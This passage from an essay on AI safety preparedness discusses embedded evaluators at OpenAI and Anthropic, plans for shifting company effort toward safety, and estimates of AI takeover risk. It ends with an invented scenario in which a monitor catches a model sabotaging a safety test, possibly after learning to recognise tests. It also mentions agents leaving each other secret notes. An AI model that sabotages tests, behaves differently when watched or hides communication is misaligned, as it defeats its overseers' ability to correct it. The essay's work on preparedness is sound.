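OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it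 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

These rules could bring back some of the delay that embedding removes. The first person to notice a dangerous model might well be an engineer who has not been approved. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

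The pilots are also short. If Apollo's team started when OpenAI announced the programme, it would leave in mid-March 2027 and would not be there for an emergency that April. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

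### Plans for when to shift effort

Clymer's plan is for an imaginary company called Magma, which is within a few months of the most advanced developers and cares only about preventing extreme disasters. Magma should improve its models at nearly full speed, with safety preparation slowing it by less than about 5%, until AI has made AI software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 models. Magma should use most of its safety resources to prepare for later models rather than to reduce the risks of current ones, which Clymer expected to be low.

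Magma would prepare by warning the public, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and improving security. Some security work, such as building protections into chips, has to start years ahead. Getting ready to have AI do the research matters because most of the progress might come in a short period near the end. For example, if AI made safety research ten times as fast for eight months, researchers would do more than six years' work.

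After the threefold speed-up, Magma should choose a coordinated pause whenever one is plausible. If no pause is available and Magma is among the leaders, it would keep going and try to build AI that can safely take over the research. If rivals were about to leave it far behind, it might stop all capabilities research and move its people and chips to safety while it still had some influence. The share of its effort going to safety would then rise from a few per cent to nearly all.

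Clymer calls the threefold figure fairly arbitrary, but companies may already have reached it. Clymer estimates that it corresponds to overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice as fast, though the low end of its range doesn't exceed 1.5. The two measures aren't identical, but a company following the plan should at least have been looking for a coordinated pause by then, as Anthropic was.

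The advice to companies that are falling behind is less convincing as a way to influence rivals. One commenter on the plan guessed a 15% chance that other developers would listen if the leading company shut down and explained why, but expected them to ignore a company that wasn't in the lead. The extra safety research would still be useful if the leaders adopted its results.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has instead sorted plans by the amount of political will to reduce the danger. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the plans at either end. Plan D assumes that perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, which would be 1% of a research staff of 1,000. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt tentatively estimates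 that the chance of AI taking control from people falls from about 45% under Plan D to about 7% under Plan A.

That is a fall of about 84%, but the figures are one person's guesses, and they don't show how much of the fall would come from companies redirecting their staff. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people suggests that at least one company had gone beyond Plan D by late 2026, though the world was still far from Plan A. (Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has proposed a different "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China to buy time, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes.)

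### Agreements drafted before a crisis

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that people must develop the tools and plans for an AI crisis long before it arrives. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) looked to earlier crises for evidence that such preparation works. They argue that governments probably won't agree on binding AI rules until a crisis makes inaction untenable, and that they should have agreements drafted by then.

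The study's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. The study describes the result as protection for the ozone layer, but HFCs do little harm to ozone, and the main reason to cut them is that they warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment years earlier, so negotiators had a text to work from once governments were willing. The draft shortened the last stage of the negotiations, but political support still took years to build, and the study doesn't estimate how much time the draft saved.

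Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling the core of an agreement early, including its main obligations and how to enforce them. The rest would consist of parts that governments can add or change to suit the crisis. AI companies could prepare a contract for sharing safety results in the same way and ask competition authorities to approve it in advance, since the American penicillin makers needed waivers from competition law before they could cooperate. The study proposes that companies agree on their roles in a crisis, though it describes such agreements as very unlikely while competition is so intense.

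Its three case studies also support naming authorities beforehand. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act quickly. Regulators later added automatic triggers, so that a large bank whose score passes a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, malicious software locked computers in more than a third of the organisations that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Some others shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't come early enough. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response, and countries mostly went their own way. Three selected cases can't show how much preparation helps, and all three concern governments rather than companies.

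The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat. Regulators first authorised BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, about 325 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The large trial alone took 114 days, so faster manufacturing alone could not have met a 100-day target. Regulators would have to accept smaller trials or rely on existing evidence about related viruses. The target doesn't prove that this is possible, but it shows what preparation is needed. The counterpart in alignment would be to study many kinds of failure in advance, so that a new one might resemble something researchers already knew how to measure.

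### Objections to planning

Plans go out of date quickly because an AI company may replace its strongest model several times a year. A project list written for chatbots would be little use against agents that leave each other secret notes. Clymer agrees that planning is hard, but argues that much of the work has to begin years before the danger is visible. Some parts of a plan also last longer than others. A company might need to revise its project list with every new model, while the person authorized to stop a training run could stay the same for years. This is the Chatham House idea of a fixed core with replaceable parts.

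Reserving staff and compute need not take much from a company's other work. People with pause roles keep their normal jobs and lose little work time except when training for those roles. A company can use reserved chips for jobs that it can interrupt at short notice. If it reserved 10% of its chips and interruptions wasted a tenth of their compute, it would lose 1% of its total compute. Keeping the reserve when a product team wants it is harder, as the Superalignment team's unfilled requests for chips suggest.

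The most serious objection is that companies can use a plan as an excuse for delay. A company that has roles for a pause and a list of projects can always say that it will shift when the time comes, and Clymer's plan explicitly calls for building stronger models first. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that most good safety practices have been known from the start, but companies don't adopt them under competition, so someone has to enforce them. If that is right, better plans would remove only the smaller part of the delay.

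A company can partly answer this by publishing the threshold that triggers its plan and letting outsiders measure whether it has been reached. It would then be obvious if the company crossed the threshold and carried on as before. The company could also rehearse the plan every year and have evaluators report how long each step took. Neither measure would force an unwilling company to act, but refusing both would give outsiders good reason to doubt its promises.

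### A first month with 1,000 researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 1,000 researchers, including 60 alignment specialists who can each teach three newcomers. On a Monday, a monitor detects the company's strongest model sabotaging a safety test. The duty officer stops the model's training that morning, and by evening the embedded evaluators have confirmed from the logs that the sabotage was real.

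The pause roles take effect on Tuesday. Of the other 940 researchers, 180 join the alignment specialists and 160 go to security and monitoring. The remaining 600 keep existing products running or do other research that doesn't make the strongest models more capable. The specialists then spend three days replacing the third of the project list that doesn't fit the emergency. Agents based on an older, trusted model start on the projects that have reliable scores.

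| Step | Days without preparation | Days with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the danger and decide | 7 | 1 |
| Assign people | 5 | 1 |
| Choose projects and supervisors | 7 | 3 |
| Set up secure access and chips | 5 | 2 |
| Left for experiments in a 30-day month | 6 | 23 |

Preparation gives the newcomers 17 more days of experiments, but those days may not produce more research at first. If an untrained newcomer does a tenth of a specialist's work, 180 newcomers add 306 specialist-days of research in that time. Teaching them takes half of the 60 specialists' time, or 510 specialist-days, so the company loses research overall in the first month.

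Two weeks of training beforehand could change this. If each newcomer could then do 30% of a specialist's work and needed half as much teaching, the newcomers would add 918 specialist-days of work over the same 17 days, and teaching them would take 255. Training 180 people for two weeks a year would take 360 working weeks out of roughly 46,000, or less than 1% of the company's research time.

On day 30 the evaluators compare the results with the failure criteria the specialists wrote into the project list. If the model still sabotages new tests, its training stays stopped and the newcomers stay where they are. If the evaluators see no more sabotage, they still have to find out whether the model has stopped sabotaging tests or has learned to recognise them.
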